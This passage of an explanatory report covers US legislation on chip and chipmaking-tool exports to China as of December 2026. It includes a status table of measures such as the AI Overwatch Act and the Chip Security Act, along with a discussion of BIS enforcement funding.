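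On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators released the text late on 8 December with all three bills in it. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes. The president would still have to sign it.

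| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for high-end tools going anywhere in China | Law |
| Licences for other tools and parts going to listed companies and advanced fabs | Law |
| Affiliates Rule | BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 |
| MATCH Act, on allied controls and servicing | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes |
| AI Overwatch Act, barring sales of the most powerful AI chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes |
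| Chip Security Act, on tracking AI chips | In the defence bill, awaiting final votes |
| Ban on all 300-millimetre tools and tracking of chipmaking machines | Committee recommendations |

The rules for chipmaking tools may change largely because of a dispute over AI chips. Two of the three bills are about AI chips, and much of the political momentum came from concerns about them. Lawmakers rallied behind the package after a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and bipartisan criticism over whether the company's leadership had complied with export controls, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

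A statute would have a clear advantage over a BIS rule because a president can't suspend an act of Congress as easily, unless the act itself allows it. The administration suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks as part of a trade truce. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* contrasts the present with an earlier period when governments did not use export controls as leverage in negotiations.

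The defence bill sets policy, but BIS gets its enforcement money through the annual spending laws. In fiscal 2025 it had about $191 million for all its work, including enforcement. Applied's penalty alone was larger, but penalties go to the Treasury and BIS can't spend them. The committee asked Congress for a dramatic increase in funding, along with better computer systems, easier hiring and more investigators and lawyers working on China. A ban on machines might save BIS some of the effort it now puts into tracing the owners of fabs. Controls on components would need many more staff, because BIS would have to follow small parts through thousands of ordinary sales.
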